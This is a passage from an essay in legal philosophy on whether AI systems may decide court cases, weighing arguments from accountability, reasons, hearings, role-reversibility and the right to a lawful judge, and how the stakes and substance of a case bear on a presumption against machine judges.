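Later writers have tried to supply one. Five of their arguments follow, each with its premises. To see which depend on the system making mistakes, suppose the company improves its eviction system until it never gives an answer the law rules out. Where the law allows two answers, this perfect system picks one.

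### Someone has to answer for the order

Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, distinguishes three things that can go wrong when nobody can see how a system reaches its decisions:

- The decisions may be *inferior*, because nobody can check and improve them.
- They may be *impermissible*, which for Chesterman mainly means that they rely on something like race or sex. A judge may not give one race longer sentences even if a statistical model supports it.
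- They may be *illegitimate*, because in some decisions the process matters as much as the answer.

The claim about core judicial functions uses "impermissible" in a broader sense, and among Chesterman's categories it belongs under illegitimacy.

Chesterman contrasts courts with medicine. Regulators may approve a drug without knowing exactLY how it works if trials show that it does more good than harm. But a court's authority, in his view, comes from proper process and from reasoning that the public can follow. In a later essay, he adds that an answer can matter less than how and why someone reached it and who can be held accountable for its consequences.

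A system that published full and truthful reasons would meet much of the worry about opacity. Accountability is harder to supply by technical means, and an argument based on it runs as follows:

1. A court may use force against a person only if some identifiable person answers for the decision.
2. To answer for a decision is to be open to questions, criticism and blame for having made it.
3. A machine is not open to blame, and in an AI determination no person made the decision.
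4. So a court may not use force on the strength of an AI determination.

*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, an essay published by the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, supports the third step. It argues that to blame someone is to feel something like resentment, which makes sense towards a person who punches you but not towards a cat that bites you. It argues that computers are and always will be like the cat in this respect, so if a computer made an original decision, there would be nobody to hold responsible for it.

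Some people may find that gap convenient. Chesterman cites a survey in which Canadian lawyers and judges did not consider risk-assessment tools especially reliable, but liked them partly because using them gave protection from blame.

One objection is that many people would answer for the eviction system, including the legislators who authorised it, the officials who bought it and the engineers who built it. Moor concluded that, because a computer cannot be sued, the people who use it have a continuing duty to show that it is competent and that using it is better than using a person. Judges are also not very accountable themselves, since they are immune from lawsuits and, in the American federal courts, have life tenure.

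A defender can reply that the officials answer for a policy, whereas the tenant wants someone to answer for her eviction. A judge must sign the reasons for evicting this tenant on these facts, and the tenant, the appeal court and the local newspaper can all challenge those reasons. So even a judge who faces no penalty answers for the individual decision in a way the officials do not.

Jurors are a more awkward case because they give no reasons and return to private life after the trial. Chesterman points out that a judge guides them and can often set aside a verdict that no reasonable jury could have reached. But the county could do the same by letting a judge set aside any decision of the system that no reasonable judge could have reached. If that is enough accountability for a jury, it's hard to see why it would not be enough for the system.

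The accountability argument is much weaker against a perfect system, because people mostly want someone to blame when something has gone wrong. It still applies where the law allowed either answer. If a tenant with one working radiator loses her home because the system found it fit to live in, when the opposite finding would have been equally lawful, it seems reasonable for her to demand that a person take responsibility for that choice. The argument therefore applies best to orders and evaluative judgments. It gives little reason to stop a machine from finding that she sent a message in November, as long as a judge is responsible for what follows from the finding.

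### The right outcome for the right reason

Ebrahimi Afrouzi assumes that the predictions are accurate and asks what could still be missing. He imagines a Martian physicist in a deterministic universe who can predict, from the position of every particle, exactly what ink a judge's printer will leave on the page. He also imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts the same page from patterns of characters in earlier texts. Both produce, word for word, the judgment a human judge would have written.

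Suppose a judge orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. A Martian judge who reached the decision by tracking particles could honestly explain it only in terms of particles, and a monster who reached it by matching patterns of characters could cite only those patterns. Neither explanation would justify making Tom pay, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could fairly laugh and walk away. If a human judge said she ruled against Tom because she had missed lunch, that would not justify the ruling either.

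The argument can be put in four steps:

1. In any desirable legal system, a valid judgment must rest on a rationale, which is a reason that at least aims to justify it.
2. An AI system's decisions rest on correlations in data, whatever reasons it prints with them.
3. A correlation does not aim to justify anything.
4. So an AI determination is not a valid judgment in any desirable legal system.

The rationale need not be a good one, since a judge who misreads the statute has still offered the right kind of reason. The argument also doesn't apply to every job. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts the markets, because the economist already relies on correlations. This argument is a more careful version of Weizenbaum's complaint about bases, and it directly contradicts Moor, because on this view a decision's validity depends partly on how the judge reaches it.

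The law professor Eugene Volokh takes the opposite view in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He would have experts compare an AI judge's opinions with those of ordinary judges, without knowing who wrote which. The AI would pass if its opinions were at least as persuasive as the average judge's. He tests for persuasiveness rather than correctness because hard cases have no agreed answer. The AI would not have to explain why it reached its result, only give reasons that support it. Once it does that well enough, he writes in a passage that Ebrahimi Afrouzi quotes, "there will be little reason to prefer human judges" for the overwhelming majority of legal questions, including those that reach the Supreme Court.

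Volokh's approach has a lot in its favor, and lawyers already read opinions in much the way he recommends. A clerk may have drafted the text, and nobody knows what moved the judge, but later courts follow the reasoning if it is sound. A precedent would be no weaker if its main idea turned out to have come to the judge in a dream. If the eviction system gives the tenant reasons, she can check them against the statute and her own text messages, and appeal if they don't hold up. If they do, she has verified everything she could have verified about a human's decision.

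Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that such reasons show only that someone could justify the decision. A bystander could also justify a decision made by studying the planets. He accepts that a society could set up courts on Volokh's model, but thinks it should not. In many cases no outcome is right before a court has decided, so the outcome is right partly because it came from a process that people can defend. He thinks a process that decides by reasons is easier to defend than one that decides by correlations.

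The weak point in this argument is the assumption that AI systems cannot decide by reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that when an AI "decides" a case, it predicts what people will regard as the right decision. That does not describe all AI well. Chesterman recalls that in 2016 Google's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that no human would have played, and that a later version learned from the rules alone. These programs were designed to win, not to gain human approval. But winning is a much clearer target than justice, so the example only partly counters Ebrahimi Afrouzi's claim.

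Ebrahimi Afrouzi's defense of human judges raises a further difficulty. Their decisions arise from brain processes, which don't justify anything either, but he answers that judges reason at a higher level than their neurons. The company could likewise say that its system's reasoning emerges from the arithmetic. He rejects the comparison because, in his view, a computer's processes reduce to the activity of its circuits, while thoughts don't reduce to the activity of neurons. Someone who believes that the system reasons is unlikely to accept this. Rerunning the tenant's file without her message would show whether the message made a difference, but not whether the system had treated it as a *reason*, and it isn't clear what experiment could.

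Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument applies even to the perfect system, because he assumes complete accuracy from the start. It is less clear which decisions the argument covers. He regards juries as the one objection that may still need an answer, since a jury gives no rationale and its members may vote the same way for different reasons. One answer he sketches is that juries settle questions of fact, for which causal and statistical explanations are suitable. He recognises that this would leave no objection of this kind to an AI juror. It would also let the eviction system decide whether the tenant complained about the heating, which determines who wins her case.

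### Giving reasons and being heard

A tenant might accept that there were good reasons for the decision and still complain that nobody had listened to her. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought adjudication differs from other ways of settling things, such as voting or bargaining, because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and arguments. The law also gives weight to the reasons for a decision, not only to its result. Chesterman notes that in common-law countries only the legal basis of a decision binds lower courts, that appeal courts look for errors in the reasons, and that giving no reasons can itself be a ground of appeal.

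An argument for human judges on this basis might go:

1. Before a court uses force against a person, it owes her a hearing and reasons, even if they would not change the result.
2. A hearing requires a person to attend to what she says, and reasons are something that one person gives another.
3. In an AI determination, no person listens and no person gives reasons.
4. So an AI determination denies her something that the court owes her.

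Suppose an automated system could always decide eviction cases correctly from the written file, before the tenant had said a word. If hearings were only a way of avoiding mistakes, a county that used the system could cancel them all. Many people would feel that a tenant evicted without a hearing had lost something, even if she deserved to lose the case. That supports the idea that a hearing has some value apart from its effect on the result, but it doesn't show that a human has to conduct it.

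A critic can object to the second step that a machine might hold a better hearing than a judge. It would read every message, let the tenant talk for an hour and ask her about the dates she had mixed up. A judge with two minutes for each file can do none of this. If what the tenant said reliably changed the outcome whenever it should, she would be taking part in the way Fuller described.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which participants judged proceedings led by a human to be fairer than proceedings led by an AI. The gap shrank when the AI gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret, and the researchers thought such steps might close it. The preference for a human seemed to come more from a belief that the human would be accurate and thorough than from doubts about whether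 the parties could have their say.

If that is right, much of the public's unease comes from expecting the machine to make errors, and it should fade if people come to trust the machine's accuracy. Such unease is poor evidence for a duty that is supposed to hold however accurate the machine becomes.

Stronger results would not have settled the moral question either, since people may trust a court that has no right to decide their cases. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) criticise theorists who confuse an automated system's legitimacy with public acceptance of it. Perceptions still matter to the county because people are more likely to obey a court they consider fair. But obedience is a consequence, so it belongs in the calculation of costs and benefits.

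Defenders of the argument need to say what a flawless machine hearing would lack, and the best comparison is an apology. A landlord's software might send a tenant a message that admits every fault, expresses regret and refunds a month's rent. She could still say that nobody had apologised to her, and better software would not change that. If a hearing is like an apology, it also needs a person. Weizenbaum seems to have meant something like this when he wrote about treating people as whole persons.

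The comparison is more convincing in some cases than in others. A person facing a criminal conviction may well care that another person has looked at her and listened. Two insurers disputing a clause probably don't, and a tenant in an eviction case may care far more about keeping the flat. A defender of the argument can reply that the tenant is owed a person's attention whether or not she wants it, though presumably she could then decline it.

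If a system never made mistakes, hearings would not be needed to catch them, and their only remaining value would be that a person pays attention to the parties. That attention matters mainly when the facts are disputed or the court must judge someone's conduct. It is a weaker reason to keep machines from deciding pure questions of law, which appeal courts often settle on written arguments. It also offers little to a tenant who loses by default because she never answered the complaint.

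### A judge who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that judgment should be "role-reversible", meaning that the person who judges could also be the person judged. Jurors meet this condition, even though they need not give reasons or answer to anyone for their verdicts. A juror who sends a defendant to prison can think that, with worse luck, she might have been the defendant. They believe role-reversibility makes judgment a form of self-rule, and they consider it one of the best reasons for keeping juries. They would accept robot judges and jurors only once courts also had robot defendants.

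In outline:

1. In a democracy, those who apply the law to others must be people to whom others could apply it in turn.
2. No court can evict, fine or imprison a machine in the way it can a person.
3. So in a democracy a machine may not apply the law to people.

A favourable review on the legal website Jotwell treats the same condition as part of the rule of law. According to the review, authoritarian legal systems, which place the authorities above the people they judge, are among those that most favour automatic judgments of guilt.

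One difficulty is that many judges are role-reversible only in theory. A judge who owns a house and has a secure salary will almost certainly never be evicted over unpaid rent. Unlike a machine, she could be, but it's unclear how much that should comfort a tenant facing eviction. If the argument is about sympathy for people in the tenant's position, it seems to favour judges who rent or have been poor. If it is only about everyone being subject to the same law, the judge's house doesn't matter, but then the argument gives no reason to expect that she will understand what an eviction is like.

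Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility is valuable as a means to other ends, which a society with AI judges might achieve differently, so it may be necessary only while judges are human. One such end might be to stop a ruling class from imposing burdens that it will never bear. An AI judge gains nothing from ordering evictions. The legislators who write the law and the engineers who build the system could rig the law in their own favour, but they remain subject to it.

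Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that self-rule has value beyond producing lenient or impartial decisions. On this view, citizens govern themselves partly by judging one another, much as they do by voting. Voting would still have a point even if a computer could predict every election perfectly, because if the prediction replaced the vote, the result would no longer be something the voters had done. Someone might reply that there is no comparable loss when a computer decides a small-claims dispute over a faulty toaster. The answer probably has to be that some judgments express a community's authority more than others do.

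The role-reversibility argument applies even to a machine that never errs, because the machine still cannot be a defendant. But it keeps its full force only if role-reversibility matters for its own sake. The argument fits verdicts of guilt and sentences best, followed by evaluative standards like "unfit to live in". It is less relevant to whether a notice arrived within 90 days. It also fits badly when both parties are companies, since no judge could be in a company's position.

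### The right to a lawful judge

The remaining argument starts from court decisions that treated trial by the wrong kind of judge as a violation in itself. During Prohibition, the village of North College Hill in Ohio had its mayor try people accused of possessing alcohol. The mayor convicted Ed Tumey and fined him $100. Besides his salary, the mayor collected fees from people he convicted but nothing from those he acquitted, and he received $12 from Tumey's case. The state argued that Tumey was plainly guilty and had received the lowest fine available. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that Tumey had a right to an impartial judge, whatever the evidence against him.

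*Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020) concerned the appointment of judges to Iceland's new Court of Appeal. An expert committee had named the 15 best candidates for the court's 15 posts, but the justice minister replaced four of them with candidates the committee had ranked lower. One of the minister's four choices then sat on the appeal of Ástráðsson, who had admitted to driving offences. Nobody accused that judge of having a stake in the case. Iceland's Supreme Court agreed that the minister had broken the rules but let the conviction stand.

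The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of a convicted man's right to a "tribunal established by law". He did not have to show that a properly appointed judge would have ruled differently. The court has no power to annul a conviction, and it awarded him no damages. It also said that not every irregularity violates this right. It asked whether the breach was manifest, whether it concerned a fundamental rule of judicial appointments, and whether the national courts had dealt with it effectively.

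Together with *Gomez*, these cases suggest the following argument:

1. Everyone has a right to a lawful and impartial tribunal, and a court can violate it without reaching a wrong result.
2. A lawful tribunal consists of human beings.
3. A machine is not a human being.
4. So an AI determination violates the right, however accurate it is.

The cases establish the first step but not the second. Taft was concerned about temptation, and a program has no salary to tempt it. On that point the eviction system looks better than the mayor, at least if the company earns the same whoever wins. If landlords' associations were the company's best customers, *Tumey* would be a serious problem for the county. In Iceland the minister had broken the rules for choosing judges. If a legislature assigned eviction cases to the system by statute, and the county followed the statute exactly, there would be no similar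 breach.

The Icelandic judgment gives some support to the case against delegation. The Grand Chamber described a tribunal as composed of judges selected on merit, which covers both technical competence and moral integrity. A perfect system would have the competence, but integrity is harder to ascribe to it, because integrity normally means doing the right thing when one could profit from doing otherwise. However, the court was concerned with a minister favouring certain candidates, not with software, so it would be a stretch to treat one phrase as a ruling that no machine can be a judge.

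This argument has the widest reach. A right about who sits in judgment applies equally to findings of fact, rulings on law and orders, and a perfect record does not defeat it. But like the rules against delegation, it is little help against a legislature that no constitution or treaty restrains. If a statute handed the tenant's case to an automated system, her lawyer would have to explain why a human judge matters in order to show that the statute wronged her. The lawyer might say, for example, that a human judge is answerable for the order, gives her a person's attention or lives under the same law. How convincing that sounds will probably depend on what the court is about to do to her.

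## How the effect on rights strengthens the presumption

A tenant who wants a human judge to decide whether she keeps her flat may not care who decides whether she overstayed at a parking meter. A presumption against AI determination can allow for this difference by requiring a court to have stronger reasons for letting a machine decide the more seriously the decision affects a person's rights.

That effect, the rights impact, has four components: which right the decision affects, how gravely, how reversibly, and whether the state uses force to carry it out. Six kinds of decision, ranked roughly from least to most:

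| Decision | Right and typical effect | Can a later court undo it? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | Property: the price of a few meals | Yes, with a refund | Seizure of money or goods if the driver doesn't pay |
| Small debt | Property: perhaps some weeks' income | Mostly | The same |
| Eviction | Home: a family has to move, perhaps to a shelter | Seldom, once someone else has moved in | Officers remove the family |
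| Loss of child custody | Family life: a parent rarely sees a child | The order can change, but the lost years don't come back | Officers may take the child |
| Deportation | Residence, family life and sometimes life itself | Sometimes, but not if the person is killed on return | Officers detain and remove the person |
| Imprisonment | Liberty: months or years in a cell | Release and compensation, but not the time served | Continuous, for the whole sentence |

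The order is debatable near the bottom. Many parents would rather spend a month in prison than lose a child for good, and there is no agreed way to weigh the components against each other. The impact also depends on the person. A fine is easy to reverse for a driver who can pay now and wait for a refund, but a man who lives in his car may lose his home if the city tows it.

Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, ranks cases similarly in *AI and Civil Justice* (2026). He guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle, but would want a human if they could lose their liberty, their home or access to their children, or face financial ruin. He bases this on discussions during a review of the civil courts ten years earlier, and he expects the line between the two kinds of case to move.

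People's preferences may not follow the ranking exactly. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who headed civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, once said that people would never accept machines making emotional decisions about their lives. He softened that view in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2025), accepting that some people might prefer a machine even for child custody because it would take the emotion out of the decision.

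### A better decision-maker or a different one

The obvious response to higher stakes is to demand fewer mistakes. It takes a further argument to show that they call for a person.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines procedural fairness as a legal requirement that increases with a decision's significance and its impact on rights. Sometimes the law also changes who decides, though *Gomez* illustrates this only for human officials. In that case, magistrates could try minor crimes by consent but could not select a felony jury over an objection.

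Whether a loss can be reversed bears more directly on the need for human judges. Suppose a court has a duty to have a person consider a case before the loss becomes final. If a machine fines a driver, a judge who reviews the case a month later can still fulfil that duty, because the court can return the money. A month may be too late for a family that a machine has had deported to a country where they are in danger. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) makes the related point that a government may use AI to set the amount of a pension, but a final court decision is the pensioner's last chance to challenge it.

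The use of force also strengthens the presumption, because the arguments from accountability and role-reversal were largely about coercion. It seems worse for a prisoner to be locked in a cell when nobody decided to lock it than for a driver to get a £40 bill that nobody decided to send.

Outside the courts, too, the gravity of a matter can change what people are owed. Armies send officers to tell parents that their child has died, although a text message would be just as accurate and would arrive sooner. But this example shows only that the parents are owed a person to deliver the news. They would have no complaint if software had compiled the casualty list, and a court could likewise let a machine decide a case and send a judge to announce the result. To rule that out, a defender of human judges has to show that grave decisions need a person to make them, not just to deliver them kindly.

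### Dworkin on moral harm

The best-known account of why grave cases deserve special procedures is Dworkin's essay "Principle, Policy, Procedure," in *A Matter of Principle* (1985). It starts from a puzzle about innocent people's right not to be convicted. Suppose that juries of twenty-five would be slightly more accurate than juries of twelve, but would make trials much longer and more expensive. If defendants have a right to the most accurate trial possible, every court that uses twelve jurors violates it. But if they have no right to any level of accuracy, the state may set its procedures by ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

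Dworkin looks for a middle position by separating two harms. *Bare harm* is the suffering and frustration that a punishment causes, whether or not the person deserved it. *Moral harm* is the further injury of being treated unjustly. Moral harm is objective, so a wrongly convicted person suffers it even if nobody discovers the mistake, while a guilty person who sincerely feels wronged does not. If a state executes a sick old man for a treason he did not commit, the bare harm might be small on a cold calculation, but the moral harm is very great.

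Dworkin concludes that people have two procedural rights, one to procedures that give the risk of moral harm its proper weight and one to have the community weigh that harm consistently across its law. Neither entitles them to the greatest possible accuracy. He suggests that a fair society might treat an unjust conviction as a greater moral harm when the punishment is graver, which would explain why a court may deal with a parking fine in five minutes but not a murder charge. He also thinks it can be right to accept more mistakes overall to avoid the worse kind, as courts do when they require proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

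Dworkin also applies the distinction to civil cases, so on his view a tenant who loses her home through a court's mistake suffers more than the loss of the home. But a landlord who wrongly loses suffers moral harm too, and Dworkin says civil law generally assumes that this harm is equal whichever side wrongly loses. This can reduce how many times worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose the bare harm of a wrongful eviction is 10 units and that of a wrongful refusal to evict is 1. If each also involves 5 units of moral harm, the totals are 15 and 6, and a wrongful eviction is two and a half times as bad as a wrongful refusal instead of ten times as bad.

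Dworkin's rights concern the risk of a wrong result, which is a larger difficulty for defenders of the presumption. A system that halved the number of wrongful convictions would also halve the moral harm they cause, so his argument seems to favour it. He allows that moral harm depends partly on how an injustice comes about. Framing an innocent person is worse than convicting her by mistake, because it involves a lie and a special insult to her dignity. A defender could add that being sentenced by something that cannot respect anyone is also an insult. But in Dworkin's comparison both defendants are innocent. The presumption requires a moral harm that people suffer even when the machine is right, and his essay contains no argument for one.

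### When high stakes favour the machine

If mistakes matter more in grave cases, perhaps those cases should go to whoever makes the fewest mistakes. The private-interest factor in *Mathews* supported the same conclusion.

Let *W* be the full harm of a wrong decision, both bare and moral, and let *D* be whatever harm there is in having no person decide. With the error rates from the eviction example, the expected harm per case is:

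Judge: 0.10 × *W*

Machine: 0.05 × *W* + *D*

The judge is the better choice only if *D* is more than a twentieth of *W*, so *D* has to rise at least in proportion to the stakes.

Suppose judges convict 10% of innocent defendants and a machine convicts 5%. For an innocent woman who faces five years in prison, choosing the judge adds a 5% chance of serving that sentence, or three months of undeserved prison on average. For a driver who faces an undeserved £40 fine, the same choice costs £2 on average. Plenty of people would pay £2 to have a person hear their case, but few would serve three months in prison for it. On these figures, the presumption ought to get *weaker* as the stakes rise.

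A defender can say that *D* does rise in proportion, because being imprisoned with nobody responsible is far worse than being fined that way. That may be true, but it needs an argument, and it is hard to see how to measure *D*. Another reply is that the right to a human judge does not belong in the sum. But then the innocent woman has to face twice the risk of prison for the sake of a right she might gladly give up. If she isn't allowed to give it up, it seems to exist for someone else's benefit, perhaps the public's.

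A more promising reply is that in the gravest cases a court could imprison a defendant only if a judge finds her guilty and a machine, given the same evidence, separately reaches the same verdict. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that an innocent person goes to prison falls to 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the chance is higher, but it can't exceed the machine's 5%. So the innocent woman is at least as safe as with the machine alone, and nobody goes to prison without a human decision. The judge would have to decide before seeing the machine's verdict, to avoid automation bias.

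This arrangement would free more guilty people, as does requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. It would let a machine release someone whom a judge would have convicted, but the presumption protects the defendant, and she has no reason to object to her release. The arrangement also costs more than using either decision-maker alone. A state can afford that before it imprisons someone, but probably not for every parking fine. That is a reason to involve human judges more as the stakes rise, and it does not depend on any estimate of *D*.

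The same rule could work for deportation, where the state acts against one person. It doesn't work for custody, because one parent still has to lose when the judge and the machine disagree. Likewise, a court that leaves a tenant in the flat whenever the two disagree protects her at the landlord's expense. In disputes like these, the results-based argument keeps most of its force if the machine is more accurate.

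### How the law grades impact

Legislators have had to set these limits without resolving the philosophical questions. The French rule is one of the oldest. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* published an article about a government data project under the headline "SAFARI, or the hunt for the French". According to an official report published by Vie publique, the laws that France and other Western countries then passed aimed mainly to protect citizens from police abuse of centralised files. France's 1978 data protection law also limited judges' use of automated profiles.

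Forteza (2018), in *Amendement n° CL104*, restated the rule in wording that a committee of the National Assembly adopted that April. In translation, it says that no court decision involving an assessment of a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of their personality. The next sentence forbids basing other decisions with legal or significant effects on automated profiling *alone*. The sentence about courts omits "alone", so judges apparently may not base a decision on such a profile even in combination with other evidence. The rule makes no exception for accurate profiles. It seems to forbid criminal sentences based even partly on a risk score like the one in *Loomis*, which the Wisconsin court allowed as one factor among several.

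But the French rule does not distinguish between a fine and a prison sentence. It also concerns evaluations of personality. A system that reads text messages to find out whether a tenant reported a broken heater is probably not evaluating her personality, so the rule might not stop it from deciding her case.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the provision at issue in *SCHUFA*, covers a fully automated decision only if it "produces legal effects" concerning a person or "similarly significantly affects" them, in the text Vos quotes. This threshold separates serious decisions from trivial ones, such as which advertisement a website displays, but it does little to rank court cases, because an order to pay €20 has legal effects just as a prison sentence does.

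The United Kingdom kept this threshold when it reformed its own version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton explains, but it relaxed the rules for decisions that meet it. FSP's *UK data protection reform and maintaining adequacy* notes that organisations may now use automated decisions in wider circumstances. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) describes the data regulator's draft guidance, which covers four safeguards and new conditions for "special category" data, including information about health and ethnic origin. These conditions depend on how sensitive the data is, which may not match how much the decision matters. For example, an eviction decided from a rent ledger might not trigger them, even though a dispute over a disabled driver's parking permit could.

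Canada's directive has the most detailed scale. It applies to administrative decisions by about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers decisions about who may enter the country, but not court judgments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text sets four levels of impact. Effects are usually reversible and brief at Level I, probably reversible and short-term at Level II, can be difficult to reverse and ongoing at Level III, and are often irreversible and perpetual at Level IV. A system may make the final decision at Levels I and II, but a human must make it at Levels III and IV.

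The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025 (*Progress on AI in government*). Its 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and added that people must review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. Guidance from May 2026 still requires more human involvement at higher levels.

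That guidance, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, also shows how officials calculate the level. They answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and a project reaches Level III at 51% of the maximum. The questions about impact on people and the environment are worth at most 52 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about data, and a question about the type of decision is worth up to 8. So a decision with the worst possible effects would score only 60 points on the impact and decision-type questions, or 36% of the maximum, which is Level II. A real system for deporting people would probably score enough on other questions to reach Level III, for example because it used sensitive data. But the level measures the risk of the whole project, and the impact on rights is only one part of that.

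The tool also deducts 15% from the risk score if a department earns at least 80% of the points available for managing risk. For example, the deduction would take a project from 95 points (56%, in Level III) to about 81 points (48%), and under the draft's rules the system could then make the final decision by itself. This makes sense if the human is there to reduce risk, since other precautions can also reduce it, but better data checks and audit trails are no substitute for a human decision if the person affected is owed one.

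### Small claims

If the presumption is weakest where the impact is lowest, small claims are the natural place to start using machines. Vos (2026), in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, argues that courts should spend fewer resources on the smallest disputes than on the most serious. Most people, he says, are content with a rougher solution to a dispute about £50 than to one about millions. He notes that eBay promises to resolve disputes within 48 hours at no charge and claims to handle 60 million a year. In an Australian lecture covered in Legal Futures' *Vos*, he predicted that economic reasons would lead people to accept machine decisions in small disputes.

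Vos wants new legislation and the parties' informed consent first. He also suggests using machines to set personal injury compensation, which can be very large, because the calculation is mechanical. Cases that are "routine" in his sense can therefore still have a high impact.

One objection to letting machines decide small claims is that a sum can be small to a judge and large to the person who owes it. A debt of £400 is two weeks' income for someone who lives on £200 a week. For someone with ten times that income, the equivalent debt is £4,000. If machines decided every claim under £1,000, the poorer debtor's case would go to a machine and the richer debtor's to a judge, although both had the same share of their income at stake.

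Since people with little money mostly have disputes about small amounts, a limit like this could create one system for the poor and another for the rich. That fits badly with Vos's statement elsewhere in his speech that people now expect justice to be equally available to the least privileged and the most wealthy.

Supporters of machine decisions can answer that the poor might get the better system. If the machine makes half as many mistakes, the people left with human judges are at a disadvantage. The complaint about two tiers therefore assumes either that the machine is worse or that a human decision is valuable for its own sake. Critics can reply that wealthy litigants would be free to demand machines too, and that choosing to keep their judges would suggest they see an advantage in human judgment.

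Supporters can also say that many people with small claims currently get no decision at all. When Briggs reviewed the civil courts in 2016, he found that their main weakness was poor access for small and moderate claims, because lawyers cost too much in proportion to the sums involved. He now expects AI to help people file so many claims themselves that the courts will need AI to cope. (A later section considers whether a shortage of judges can justify machine decisions.)

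Any such scheme needs a limit. According to Legal Futures, the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator handles two-party construction disputes up to a certain value, decided on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews its draft awards. The "robot judge" that the press wrongly attributed to Estonia would reportedly have heard only claims up to €7,000.

Money is easy to measure, but it can be a poor guide to how seriously a case affects someone's rights. A landlord might seek to evict a tenant over £900 of unpaid rent, a sum below many monetary limits, although her home is at stake. Solicitor News' *Vos signals a future where AI could rule on property disputes* reports that Vos raised the possibility at a conference of housing lawyers, so the example may not remain hypothetical. Even if the law reserved evictions for judges, a landlord could first ask a machine to rule that the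 tenant owed £900 and then use that ruling to seek her eviction. If the ruling bound the judge, the machine would already have settled the main issue. To prevent this, the law would have to let the judge decide afresh whether she owed the money.

A limit on the value of each claim also does not account for repeated claims. If a lender sues 10,000 people for £300 each, every case is small, but £3 million depends on how the system interprets one clause in the lender's standard contract. A limit can also send the wrong cases to judges, such as a £5 million dispute between two insurance companies in which nobody will lose a home or go to prison, whichever company wins.

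The law could instead use a list of consequences like Briggs's, so that a claim of any size goes to a judge if someone could lose their liberty, home or children, or become insolvent. This would include the £900 eviction and leave out the insurers. It would be harder to apply, because a debt of £400 would bankrupt some people and barely affect others. The court would have to ask about each defendant's finances before it knew who should decide the case, and many defendants in debt cases never reply.

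## How substantive content strengthens the presumption

Two people on the same income are each sued for £400. One admits borrowing the money and disputes only the interest. The other refuses to pay a roofer because, she says, he did not take reasonable care and the rain still comes in. The first case can be settled by arithmetic, but in the second someone has to decide how careful a roofer must be. Many defenders of human judges would want the presumption against AI determination to be stronger in the roofer's case, even though the sums are equal, because deciding it has more substantive content.

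### Three contrasts

Substantive content combines three contrasts that often come apart.

One distinction is between rulings on the merits, which decide who is right in the dispute, and procedural rulings, which decide how the case will go forward. A decision on whether the tenant in the eviction case gets another week to file her documents, for instance, is procedural.

Another distinction is between evaluation and calculation. To call a flat "unfit to live in", a court has to evaluate how bad the conditions are and decide how bad they must be to make a flat unfit. Adding up the rent is calculation, because anyone who repeats the steps gets the same total.

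The last distinction is between discretion and a single required answer. If the law lets a court give an evicted tenant between two and six weeks to leave, the court has discretion, because four weeks and five weeks are both lawful. If the statute sets the period at 28 days, the court has no discretion over its length.

Evaluation is different from discretion, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who believes, as Dworkin did, that hard legal questions have right answers can still accept that finding them requires evaluation. A clerk who picks Tuesday over Thursday for a hearing uses discretion but evaluates very little.

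Fact-finding fits this scheme awkwardly because it is a core judicial function with rather little substantive content. Whether the tenant reported the broken heating goes to the merits and may decide the case, but she either told the landlord or she didn't, and the court doesn't have to choose an answer or make a value judgment. Deciding whom to believe takes skill, as reading an X-ray does, but that doesn't make the question more substantive. Anyone who wants to reserve fact-finding for people therefore has to rely mainly on other arguments, such as the one about being heard.

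### Speed limits and reasonable care

Lawyers distinguish *rules*, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, from *standards*, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. The legal economist Louis Kaplow described the difference as one of timing, with a legislature giving a rule its content before people act and a court giving a standard much of its content afterwards. A driver can read the speed limit on a sign, but she may learn only from a court's judgment that 28 miles an hour was too fast on an icy road outside a school.

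In his essay with Bennett Moses and Pagallo, Chesterman uses the same two examples, speeding and negligence. Cameras already detect speeding and issue fines, and speed limits are so clear that law schools rarely teach them. Negligence law depends on what a reasonable person would do, and he warns that coding it as a formula leaves the interpretation to a programmer. He adds that even speeding may be less simple than it looks, since many places accept a "reasonable excuse".

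The best-known attempt to turn reasonable care into a formula came from an American judge, Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a landlord could salt an icy step for £20, and without salt there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a visitor will break a hip. If a broken hip counts as a loss of £15,000, the expected loss is £15 and the landlord was not negligent. If it counts as £30,000, the expected loss is £30 and he was. A program can do the multiplication, but the outcome depends on the value placed on months of pain, which the formula doesn't supply.

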